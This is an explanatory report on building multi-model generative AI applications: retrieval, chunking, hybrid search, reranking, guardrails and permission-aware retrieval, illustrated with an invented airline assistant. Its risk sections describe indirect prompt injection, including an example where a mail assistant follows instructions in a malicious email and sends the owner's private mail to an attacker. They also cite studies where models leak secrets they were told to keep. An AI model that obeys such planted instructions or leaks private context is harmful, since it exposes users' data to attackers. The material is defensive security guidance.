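# Retrieval and guardrails in generative AI applications built from several models

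## The parts of the system and the risks at each part

A generative AI application is a product in which a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, writes the answers that users read. Examples include customer-service assistants, coding tools, and search engines that reply in full sentences. Such a product often contains several models, even though it looks like a single model from the outside. One model, the *generator*, writes the answer. Others find documents for it, screen what goes in and what comes out, or choose which model should handle a request. The product also includes ordinary software, such as databases, search indexes, and login systems, and much of its safety depends on that software rather than on any model.

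*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people building agents, which are systems in which a model works through a task in several steps with the help of tools. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 59% coordinated several models and 41% used one. These figures are rough because they come from at most 86 systems, and the respondents probably lean towards the researchers' own professional networks. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, half of which combined models. Some did so to save money, using a small model for simple subtasks and a powerful one for hard ones, and some because the product needed speech as well as text. Others had built their prompts and tests around one model's behaviour and had to keep that model running alongside a newer one because the newer one broke them.

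Researchers call such a product a *compound AI system*. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, in which Matei Zaharia and colleagues argued that better results were increasingly coming from systems of several parts rather than single models. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. Each question came with a table of 200 entries, and the system had to find one entry by its ID and answer the arithmetic question in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but got the arithmetic wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arithmetic correctly but often picked the wrong entry. A system that used Claude to find the entry and Gemini to do the arithmetic scored 100%. The test is synthetic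 and both models are now old. Still, across six test sets, including this one, choosing the model for each step based on measurements improved accuracy by 5% to 70% over using one model throughout.

### Adding the parts one at a time

The simplest application sends a user's question to one model and returns its answer. Suppose an airline, invented as the example for this report, builds its support assistant this way. The assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, and one of them is "Can I get a refund for a bereavement fare?" (a reduced fare for someone travelling because a relative has died or is dying). The model can answer only from what it learned in training, which may include how airlines generally treat such fares but will not include the rule this airline changed last month or the customer's booking.

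From there, builders commonly add five things in this order: outside information for the model, guardrails, a router and a gateway, a cache, and the ability to take actions that change data. They can change the order and leave out any part the product works well without.

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the system fetches documents for a request and gives them to the generator along with the question. A model's *context* is all the text it receives for one request, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the fetched documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained the part of the search that processes questions together with the generator. To test whether a new index would update the answers,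 they asked who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders when the index matched the year, but only 12% and 4% when it did not.

So the answers followed the index. For the airline this means that a new fare rule reaches the assistant as soon as somebody replaces the document, with no retraining. It also means that a forgotten document keeps producing the old rule, just as fluently. (Few teams now train the parts together as Lewis and colleagues did. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 70% relied on prompting ready-made models and left their weights alone.)

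The airline's system uses two models to retrieve passages. An *embedding model* turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system searches by comparing embeddings, and then a *reranker*, which is slower but more accurate, reorders the passages found. These passages are *chunks*, cut from longer documents so that the system can index and retrieve each one separately.

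A *guardrail* is a check outside the generator that can block, change or redirect a request, an answer or an action. It enforces a *policy*, the written rules for what the product may do. Some guardrails are plain code, such as a pattern that recognises payment-card numbers. Others are models, such as the airline's *guard model*, which labels text as allowed or not allowed, and its *source checker*, which tests whether a drafted answer is *grounded*, meaning supported by the documents.

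An answer can be correct without being grounded in the retrieved passages. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the right answer, their system still gave it 11.8% of the time, presumably from what the generator had learned in training. A source checker should stop most such answers even though they are correct, because the airline cannot vouch for a refund rule that it can't find in its own documents.

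A *router* decides which model handles a request. The airline uses a small generator for simple questions, such as baggage limits, and a slower, more expensive large one for questions with conditions attached. Many routers are small models that classify what the user wants, but the airline starts with a few written rules. All calls to models pass through the *gateway*, a single service built from ordinary software that stores the access keys, tracks spending and keeps the logs. If a model is unavailable or not permitted to answer, the gateway can send the request to another model. This is called a *fallback*.

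A *cache* stores results so that the system doesn't have to produce them again. It can be as simple as a table of past questions and their answers. A looser kind reuses an answer when a new question is similar to an old one. This requires an embedding model and a threshold for how similar the questions must be. If the threshold is too low, a customer who asks about refunds on a bereavement fare can get the answer for a group fare.

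Up to this point the system only reads information. The last step gives it write access through tools that can, for example, cancel a booking, pay out a refund or send an email. These tools are ordinary software too, but a model's output now triggers them, and a mistake can cost money as well as mislead users.

### One request from end to end

When a customer asks the finished assistant the bereavement question, the gateway can tie the request to an account because the customer has logged in. The guard model labels the question as allowed. The cache holds no identical question, so the embedding model converts this one into numbers. The index returns the 50 nearest chunks from the airline's fare rules and help pages, and the reranker moves the five most relevant to the top. These five include the paragraph on bereavement fares and a less useful one on a partner airline's compassionate tickets.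 A database query adds the fare type and travel date from the customer's booking.

The router's rules send anything about refunds to the large generator, which drafts a reply saying that the fare is refundable before departure, the customer must send a certificate, and the airline keeps a fee. The source checker finds support for the refund and the certificate in the airline's own paragraph, but the fee comes from the partner's rules, so the checker returns the draft to the generator. The second draft leaves the fee out, passes the source checker and then the guard model, and reaches the customer. If the customer then writes "yes, please refund it", the generator fills in a request to the refund tool. The booking system makes the payment, but only after confirming that the booking belongs to this customer and that the fare permits a refund.

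That one short answer took eight model calls, two of them to the generator. The delay matters more here than in many other products. Of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, mostly because they did background work for staff. A customer in a chat window will not wait that long, so each check the airline adds has to be useful enough to justify the delay.

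### Where each risk arises

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. For the 2026 edition, it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The ranking is useful for checking which risks deserve effort, though it does not cover every risk that would concern an airline.

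Wrong answers can start in almost any part of the system. The index may hold an outdated rule, the reranker may rank the right chunk too low, the router may pick a model that is too weak, the cache may serve last month's answer, and the generator may ignore good documents and answer from its training. OWASP calls this risk misinformation, and it rose from ninth to seventh place on its list in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it is one of the top risks by number of incidents.

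Private data enters the system when users type it in or when retrieval adds it to the context, such as a chunk from an internal memo or another passenger's booking. The generator may then include it in an answer to the wrong person. The data can also leave through the gateway, if the generator runs on another company's servers, or remain in logs and caches. OWASP ranks the disclosure of sensitive information second on its list of risks for LLM applications.

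A user's message can lead the generator to produce a harmful or off-topic answer. Some users are only curious, such as those who ask an airline's assistant about elections, and others are attempting a *jailbreak*, which means trying to make a model break its rules. None of the ten entries listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* is specifically for harmful or off-topic answers. An embarrassing opinion under the company's logo is a real problem for the airline, but not primarily a security problem.

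Hidden instructions enter mainly through retrieval. OWASP ranks prompt injection, input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, as the top risk. In *indirect prompt injection*, somebody places instructions in a document or web page so that a model reading it will follow them. The user may have no part in the attack. It is possible because the generator receives the airline's instructions and the fetched documents as one stretch of text, with no hard boundary between them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk, and the count alone can't show which explanation is right.

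Unauthorised actions arise at the tools. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces them to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and the airline's system could easily have all three. The booking tool might be able to cancel flights when the assistant only needs to look them up, and it might log in with an account that can reach every passenger's booking. The assistant might also issue refunds without anyone confirming them. This risk rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking.

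A risk often enters at one part of the system and causes harm at another. OWASP describes a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages but has a plug-in that can also send them. The model follows instructions in a malicious email and sends the owner's private mail to the attacker. A read-only plug-in would have prevented the loss even if the model had followed the instructions.

### Guardrails, safety training and access control

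People often use the word "guardrail" for anything that makes an AI product safer. Using it this broadly obscures the differences between safeguards that different people control and that fail in different ways.

Before the airline rents the generator, the model's developer trains it to decline harmful requests. This safety training is stored in the model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, treat it as one layer of protection, the classifiers and filters around a deployed model as another, and monitoring after release as a third. Every layer misses some harms, so developers use several together. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to respond safely and also runs separate classifiers on inputs and outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers are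 increasingly deploying such combinations.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has both layers. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a customer's software receives the same "refusal" code whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined. A category label, such as "cyber" or "bio", identifies the classifier that acted. An engineer who ignores the label may look for the fault in the wrong place. The airline can quickly rewrite its own guard model's policy, but it has no control over a supplier's classifiers or how the supplier trained the generator.

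Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that those classifiers also cover files, search results and memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. In a retrieval system, the same question could therefore pass one day and be blocked the next because someone added a document in between.

Access control uses a table of permissions to decide who may see or change what, regardless of how a request is worded. If a customer asks for a stranger's itinerary, a guard model has to recognise from the text that something is wrong, and clever phrasing may get past it. A booking system with access control releases only the logged-in customer's records. OWASP therefore advises developers to put authorisation in the downstream systems and not to rely on a model to judge whether an action is allowed. Guardrails are for what a permission table can't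 express, such as whether a question is about air travel or whether an answer is abusive.

### False blocks and misses

A guardrail that classifies text will sometimes block legitimate text or allow text that breaks the policy. Suppose 500 of the airline's 100,000 daily requests break the policy and should be blocked, and the other 99,500 are legitimate.

| | Guardrail lets it through | Guardrail stops it |
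| --- | --- | --- |
| **Legitimate request** (99,500 a day) | Correct pass | **False block** |
| **Request that should be stopped** (500 a day) | **Miss** | Correct block |

Stopping the bereavement question because it mentions a death would be a false block by the guard model. Letting through an attempt to extract another passenger's details would be a miss, even if the booking system then refused to release them. The airline has to count the two errors separately because a single accuracy figure hides the misses, which matter most here. A guardrail that never blocked anything would be right about 99.5% of requests but would miss all 500 bad ones.

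The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers Fable 5's classifiers, which Anthropic tuned first for robustness. They tell customers to set up a fallback to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The airline could similarly pass the grieving customer to a human agent after a block, which is slower and costs more but still gets the customer an answer.

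The same table works for answers, with different rows. The source checker makes a false block when it rejects a grounded draft, and a miss when it lets an invented refund rule reach the customer.

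## Finding and arranging the material a model needs

A source checker can compare a draft only with the passages the search returns. If the search misses the airline's paragraph on bereavement fares, the best the customer can get is a reply that no answer was found. So the airline has to get retrieval right first, and much of that work happens before any customer asks a question.

### Cutting documents into chunks

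The airline's fare rules run to hundreds of pages, but most questions need only a paragraph or two, so builders split the rules into chunks. They first choose how long to make the chunks, measuring length in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A short chunk matches a narrow question more precisely because it covers only one subject, but it is more likely to separate a rule from its exception.

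Splitting documents into chunks can destroy an answer before any search takes place. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split about 21,000 paragraphs into non-overlapping chunks and discarded the very short leftovers. This removed the answers to 23 of 500 test questions when chunks were 80 tokens long, but only 3 when they were 140 tokens long. Many builders let neighbouring chunks overlap by a sentence or two to reduce this loss.

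A chunk also loses its connection to the document it came from. A sentence about a refund fee can lead to a wrong answer if nothing near it shows that it belongs to a partner airline. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested this with questions that identified a research paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. When they put the title, abstract and section markers back around the retrieved paragraphs, four of five models scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one scored lower. With only 38 answerable questions, these differences amount to a few answers per model. But the airline can easily restore this context by storing the document's title, section heading, issuing airline and effective date with every chunk.

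### Searching by words and by meaning

*Keyword search* looks for the words of the question. Its usual scoring formula, BM25, raises a chunk's score for each of those words it contains. Rare words add the most, so "bereavement" counts for far more than "fare". Repeating a word adds less each time, and a correction for length keeps long chunks from ranking higher just because they contain more words. Chip Huyen, author of *AI Engineering*, describes keyword search as much faster and cheaper than embedding search, and as a strong baseline without any tuning. It suits flight numbers and fare codes, which need an exact match. It fails when the customer and the document use different words. For example, "My dad passed away, can I get my money back?" shares almost no words with a paragraph headed "Bereavement fares: refund conditions".

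*Embedding search* can connect the two. The system looks for the chunks whose embeddings, computed in advance, have the highest *cosine similarity* to the question's embedding:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Calculating it means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings are much longer, with 384 numbers each in Muthyam's experiments. Comparing a question with every chunk takes too long in a very large index, so most systems use a faster, approximate search that occasionally misses a close match.

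### Merging the two rankings

*Hybrid search* runs both methods and combines the results. Adding their scores together makes little sense, since a cosine can't exceed 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, ignored the scores and used only each document's position in each ranking:

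score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank(d))

The sum runs over the searches, the top document in a search has rank 1, and k is a constant that they set at 60. (It has nothing to do with the k in "top k", the number of results a system keeps.) Suppose the airline's two searches rank three documents like this for the bereavement question:

| Document | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Score with k = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
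| The airline's bereavement fare rules | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| General refund page | 1 | 5 | 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318 |
| Partner airline's compassionate tickets | 9 | 1 | 1/69 + 1/61 = 0.0309 |

The right document wins because of the constant k, even though neither search ranked it first. With k = 0, the scores would be 1.00, 1.20 and 1.11, and the right document would come last, because a document ranked first in one search would outscore one ranked second in both.

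The exact value of k matters little. In a pilot that fused 30 rankings, Cormack and colleagues measured mean average precision, which summarizes how well a ranking places relevant documents. It was 0.2072 at k = 0, 0.2145 at k = 60 and 0.2098 at k = 500, while the best single ranking scored 0.2016. The airline has only two rankings to fuse, so its gain may be different. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) studied a situation closer to the airline's in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*. They tested six language models on 467 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers each need facts from several documents. Replacing BM25 with hybrid search raised accuracy by an average of 6.36 percentage points.

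### Reranking and assembling the context

An embedding model processes the question and the chunk separately, while a reranker usually processes them together and gives the pair one score. The reranker can therefore detect that a rule about refunds "before departure" doesn't help somebody who has already missed the flight. The system can't compute these scores in advance, so it reranks only the best candidates from the first search. McCleary and Ghawaly retrieved 100 chunks, reranked them and kept five. That brought the total gain over BM25 to 9.29 points, about three more than hybrid search alone.

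Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, reranked the top 20 documents and measured NDCG@10. This score adds up credit for the relevant documents in the first ten, with more credit for higher positions, and gives the total as a percentage of what a perfect ordering would earn. Reranking raised it from 45 to 49 on finance questions and from 46 to 47 on a grammar forum, and took at most 2% of the response time. In Muthyam's best configuration, by contrast, reranking changed nothing. That reranker used much the same similarity measure as the search before it, so it added little new information.

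The system then puts the chosen chunks into the context, where contradictions reduce accuracy more than length does. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long text and asked for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a small model answered correctly at least 96% of the time. With filler made of similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the river, its accuracy was between 11% and 21%. Five models tested on shorter texts were at least 97% accurate when no statement contradicted the right one, and between 25% and 52% accurate when at least one did.

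Liu traces this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each part of its context. The weights add up to one, so a near-copy of the evidence reduces the weight on the evidence itself. The weight left on the evidence predicted the errors far better than length did, though Liu did not alter the weights to test whether they cause the errors. All five models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may perform better. But if two fare rules are undated, a model of any size lacks the information to determine which is in force. The airline should remove duplicates and superseded rules before they reach the generator, along with anything this customer has no right to see.

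### Rewriting questions and querying databases

*Query rewriting* uses a model to turn a user's message into a question that makes sense by itself. For example, a customer who has asked about bereavement refunds might continue with "And what about my sister's ticket?" Searching for those words would return pages about tickets in general, so the model rewrites the message as "Can my sister get a refund for her bereavement fare?" If the customer asks about "my wife's booking" and neither the conversation nor any record shows who she is, Huyen advises that the model should return a message that the question can't be resolved, because an invented name would make the search look for the wrong person.

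Rewriting can also help when a question is already complete. In a technique called HyDE, a model writes a short imaginary answer and the system searches with that text, since an answer resembles the stored documents more than a question does. The effect depends heavily on the material. Ferrazzi and colleagues found that HyDE raised NDCG@10 from 66.2 to 81.1 when users typed claims to check against Wikipedia, but lowered it from 45.3 to 43.5 on finance questions and from 45.8 to 42.8 on the grammar forum. HyDE also took nearly half the total response time, as much as writing the answer. The airline would do better to rewrite only follow-up messages, at least until it has measured a benefit from HyDE on its own questions.

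Some answers are in database tables. To answer "How many times did I fly to Lisbon last year?", a model can write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The system gives the model the question and a description of the tables, runs the query, and passes the result to the generator. If the descriptions of all the tables don't fit into the context, an earlier step has to predict which tables the question needs. A badly written query may still run and return a plausible number, such as one that includes cancelled trips, so the error is harder to catch than a missing passage. For routine needs such as the fare type and travel date, the airline can use queries that an engineer has already written and tested. It can also give the model a database account that can only read data.

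### Letting the generator search for itself

The systems described so far search once, and the generator works with the results. The alternative is to give the generator a search tool. In McCleary and Ghawaly's version, the model writes down what information it still needs, searches, receives five chunks and an update on its remaining budget, and repeats this until it is ready to answer or the budget runs out. Such a model can read on one page that a ticket belongs to the partner airline, and then search the partner's rules.

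Searching more than once greatly improves answers to questions that need several facts. With one search, o4-mini answered 70.2% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and with two it answered 86.1%. McCleary and Ghawaly found that accuracy generally levelled off after about three searches across models and test sets. However, o4-mini kept improving, reaching 92.9% with no limit on searches, while Gemma 3 27B fell from 72.2% at three searches to 68.5% without a limit. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports an even bigger difference in finding documents. On average, the top result of a single search covered 8.41% of the documents needed, while repeated searching covered 43.49% with GPT-5-mini and 49.59% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

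Ferrazzi and colleagues saw much less benefit. Their model searched again in only 10% of cases, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before. Letting the model run the search took 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.5 times as long as a fixed sequence of steps. The benefit was probably smaller because most of their questions had only one or two relevant documents, and a second search adds little when the first can find them all.

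Long searches are also more likely to fail. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that models succeeded less often as tasks grew from 2 to 32 dependent steps, whether or not the context was long. Trimming the context, a common way to save money, made the decline steeper. For the airline's live chat, a limit of three searches is a sensible start.

### Passages, whole documents or repeated search

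Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept a million, so the airline could skip the search and put all its fare rules into every context. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 162 safety questions about three machines, using two small models from the GPT-5.4 family. The models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly with all three manuals in the context and 65.4% with passages from embedding search. The average response took 4.7 seconds with the manuals and 5.4 seconds with retrieval, but this difference could be due to chance.

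Putting the manuals in the prompt cost 11.8 cents a question, 26 times the 0.45 cents for retrieval. At the airline's 100,000 requests a day, that would be about $11,800 against $450. The gap in dollars is wider with a stronger model. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens for that model, so the same manuals would cost about $2.50 per question before any discount for text the provider has already processed. Providers can also charge a higher rate for very long prompts. In March, Simon Willison (2026) noted that Google charged more above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI above 272,000 for GPT-5.4, while Anthropic did not charge extra for long prompts to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

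Whole documents have the clearest advantage when the evidence is scattered. Banerjee and colleagues took 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly when given every needed article along with 20 irrelevant ones, and 60% when given the ten best chunks from a search over all 609 articles. This gap overstates the advantage of whole documents, because someone had already picked out the right articles. In a fairer test, in which both methods drew on the same 11 research papers, whole documents still scored higher for all five models, but by only 0.05 to 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) similarly concludes that whole documents suit evidence spread across many texts, while retrieval suits evidence concentrated in a few places, provided that the search finds them.

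Builders used to have a stronger reason to keep contexts short. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models often missed information in the middle of a long context, and builders began placing the best passages at the start and the end. The newest models have largely overcome this for simple lookups. On a test with eight similar items hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports scores of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of puzzles fell only from 44.2% to 42.0% when padding expanded the set from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, a drop that could be chance. But *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) still found a drop of 14 points when the needed fact was in the middle of 500,000 tokens.

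Finding one fact is also easier than combining many. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a pass rate of 43.9%. Some of the difficulty must come from the medicine, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will make good use of everything that fits into its context.

Combining retrieval with full documents gets most of the accuracy of using full documents every time, for much less money. The system in *Beyond the Context Window* tries retrieval first and sends a question to a model with the full documents only when retrieval looks insufficient, which happened for 18.2% of questions. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long texts, it scored 56.9%, compared with 58.4% for full documents every time and 41.2% for simple retrieval. The average cost per question fell from 8.2 cents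 to 2.4 cents. Hamilton and colleagues suggest another compromise, identifying the right machine first and loading only its manual. The airline could similarly use search to find the bereavement policy and then give the generator the whole policy, with its exceptions, instead of three fragments.

### Measuring retrieval by itself

The airline can test its search by collecting a few hundred real questions and having an employee mark the chunks that each one needs. *Recall* at k is the share of the needed chunks that appear among the top k results. *Precision* at k is the share of the top k results that the question needs. Suppose the bereavement question needs two chunks, one on refunds and one on the certificate, and the top five results include only the one on refunds. Then recall at 5 is 1/2 and precision at 5 is 1/5. Raising k never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

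Many teams report a simpler figure, the *hit rate*, which counts a search as successful if it finds at least one needed chunk. This figure can be badly misleading. In the news test by Banerjee and colleagues, the top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. An assistant built on that search could tell customers that their fare is refundable without mentioning the certificate.

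Good retrieval figures still don't guarantee good answers. Muthyam's June 2026 study classifies failures by where they occur. In a *retrieval failure*, no retrieved chunk comes from the right paragraph. In a *packing failure*, the answer is missing from the final context, for example because the chunk that held it did not fit. In a *generation failure*, the answer is in the context but the generator gets it wrong. The study used the same 500 questions in 56 runs. Of these, 32 varied the chunk size, the number of chunks retrieved and the use of reranking; 12 replaced some retrieved chunks with random ones; and 12 repeated fixed settings to measure how much the results varied.

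These are the averages from the first 32 runs. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Chunks retrieved | Right paragraph found | Answer in the context | F1 | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

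Retrieval improved with every added chunk, but the answers were best with three. Response time rose from 1.5 seconds with two chunks to 2.5 with five. In the most extreme case, with chunks of 120 tokens, going from three chunks to five raised the share of questions whose answer was in the context from 76.6% to 81.8%, but cut F1 from 0.556 to 0.242.

Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the generator or exceeded its input limit. The limit seems to explain much of the effect. The generator, FLAN-T5-base, is a small older model, and the experiment truncated its input at 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so truncation would probably have removed it first. Distraction alone also wouldn't make the scores vary so erratically. With 140-token chunks and no reranking, F1 was 0.322 for four chunks and 0.524 for five. These results don't show that three chunks is the right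 number for a current model.

The diagnostic method is more useful than the numbers. For each wrong answer in its test set, the airline can check whether the search returned the right chunk, whether that chunk reached the context, and whether the generator used it. If the search didn't return the chunk, an engineer should look at the chunking and the search. If the chunk was returned but dropped before it reached the context, the engineer should make more room in the context or remove duplicates. If the generator had the chunk and still got the refund rule wrong, a better search will not help, and the airline should try a cleaner context or a stronger model.

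## Keeping private material out of the context

Search ranks chunks by relevance, regardless of who is asking, so a search for a fare rule can also return a staff memo or another passenger's complaint. Once such a chunk is in the context, the generator may quote or paraphrase it, and instructions hidden in a web page may make the generator send the text elsewhere. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore assume that a model may leak anything it receives, and enforce permissions before the system assembles the context. The airline needs the same rule, so the generator should receive only documents that the customer is allowed to see.

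Telling the generator to keep the memo secret does not change this. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and an instruction never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests, but the researchers recovered two-digit secrets almost perfectly from answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. They also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from the leakiest model, though two of the eight showed no measurable leak at that length. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked far more under a long, detailed secrecy policy than under a one-line instruction. An attacker has to study the model beforehand and know the secret's length, so few customers could do this.

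In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) told seven models to keep a word secret and then write a story. No story contained the word, but a second model shown two stories could pick the one written with a given secret up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Short jokes leaked nothing, so an airline's brief replies probably leak less than a story would.

Models are also unreliable when they have to decide who may see what. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that write database queries under access rules, and the models that leaked less also refused legitimate requests. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), agents that received a checklist of what to verify handled at least 97.2% of restricted tasks correctly. Without the checklist, agents opened restricted records without recognising that they were restricted, which put the records in the context.

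### Filtering before or after the search

*Permission-aware retrieval* uses ordinary software to enforce access permissions. When the system indexes a document, it stores with each chunk a list of the users and groups who may read the document. When a customer asks a question, the system searches only the chunks that customer may read. The alternative is to search everything and then drop the forbidden chunks, which is easier to add to an existing index.

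Suppose the airline has put staff memos and complaint files into the same index as its fare rules. For the bereavement question, the search ranks the chunks like this:

| Rank | Chunk | May this customer read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Another passenger's complaint about a refused refund | No |
| 2 | Staff memo on when to waive the certificate | No |
| 3 | Bereavement fares: refund conditions | Yes |
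| 4 | Case notes on a third passenger | No |
| 5 | Draft of next year's bereavement rules | No |
| 6 | Staff training notes | No |
| 7 | Bereavement fares: the certificate | Yes |

If the system takes the top five chunks and then filters them, only one is left, and the rule about the certificate never reaches the generator. If the system filters first, the top five include both paragraphs and three other chunks that the customer may read. Recall at 5 is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

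Fetching more results before filtering helps only when few chunks are forbidden. If a customer may read one chunk in a hundred, and permission is unrelated to relevance, the system has to fetch about 500 chunks to keep five. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), filtering after the search lost no recall, but the system fetched 20 items and only eight distractors could take up those places. Arceo and Narsing's filter had to discard much more, and its recall at 5 fell from 1.000 in an index of 100 chunks to 0.002 in one of 50,000. They recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search, which avoids the loss.

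The same researchers tested the system with and without the permission filter. They created three fictional departments with 100 documents each and sent 300 questions from one department about another's documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of these questions retrieved forbidden text, and with checks none did. Another 90 requests written to get around the restrictions also failed, since the filter does not depend on how a request is worded. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a response that took several seconds.

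Filtering after the search can also keep forbidden text from the model, but it leaves less room for error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it insufficient by itself for regulated data, because the search has already returned the chunk and only the filter keeps it from the model. The book's example, an insurance-claims system, filters during the search and again afterwards as a second check. The airline could do the same with very little extra work.

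### Whose rights the search applies

A filter needs the identity of the user who is searching. Many applications log in to the index with a *service account*, which belongs to the application and can often read everything. If the application doesn't pass on the user's identity, the index may withhold nothing. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes two preview versions from 2025 that returned all documents to an application that presented a service key without a user's identity. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a search without a user's identity now returns only public documents.

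The application also has to check the identity it passes on. AWS's *Document-level access controls* warns that its service filters by whatever identity the application supplies and can't verify it. The airline should therefore take the identity from the login session, never from the customer's message or a field the generator fills in.

A document may also enter the index with no permissions attached. Amazon Q Business, an assistant that AWS has closed to new customers, treats such documents as public, according to AWS's *How Amazon Q Business connector crawls Confluence (Cloud) ACLs*. The airline would be safer hiding them until somebody sets the permissions.

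Permissions copied into an index go out of date. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for highly sensitive documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product. A person who had lost access to a document could still see its content until the system next read the permissions, and the customer accepted that delay. Early previews of Microsoft's own SharePoint indexer copied an item's permissions only when they first read it. The May 2026 preview picks up changes to an item's own permissions on each run, but Microsoft notes that an administrator still has to request a refresh after a folder's permissions change.

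AWS shortens the delay by filtering on the copied permissions and then checking each remaining document against SharePoint itself. A permission change usually takes effect within about two minutes. When the check can't run, the service leaves the document out and reports no error. This protects the document, but an expired certificate gives the same result as a search that found nothing, so an engineer could waste days adjusting the chunking.

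The airline can avoid most of these problems by keeping bookings out of the index and querying the booking system with the customer's own login. That system already checks who owns a record, so the results always match the customer's current access rights.

### Separating customers who share an index

Suppose the airline lets two partner airlines run their own assistants on its system. Engineers call a customer like this a *tenant*. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warns that in a shared database, a search by one group can return another group's material.

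*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) puts conditions such as "only this airline's rows" in the database, beneath the tools, instead of relying on programmers to add them to every query. Adding them by hand is the simplest protection, but with 10 tools and 20 tables there are up to 200 places to forget the condition, and a query without it can read another airline's data without producing an error. Many databases offer *row-level security*, which attaches the condition to every query automatically.

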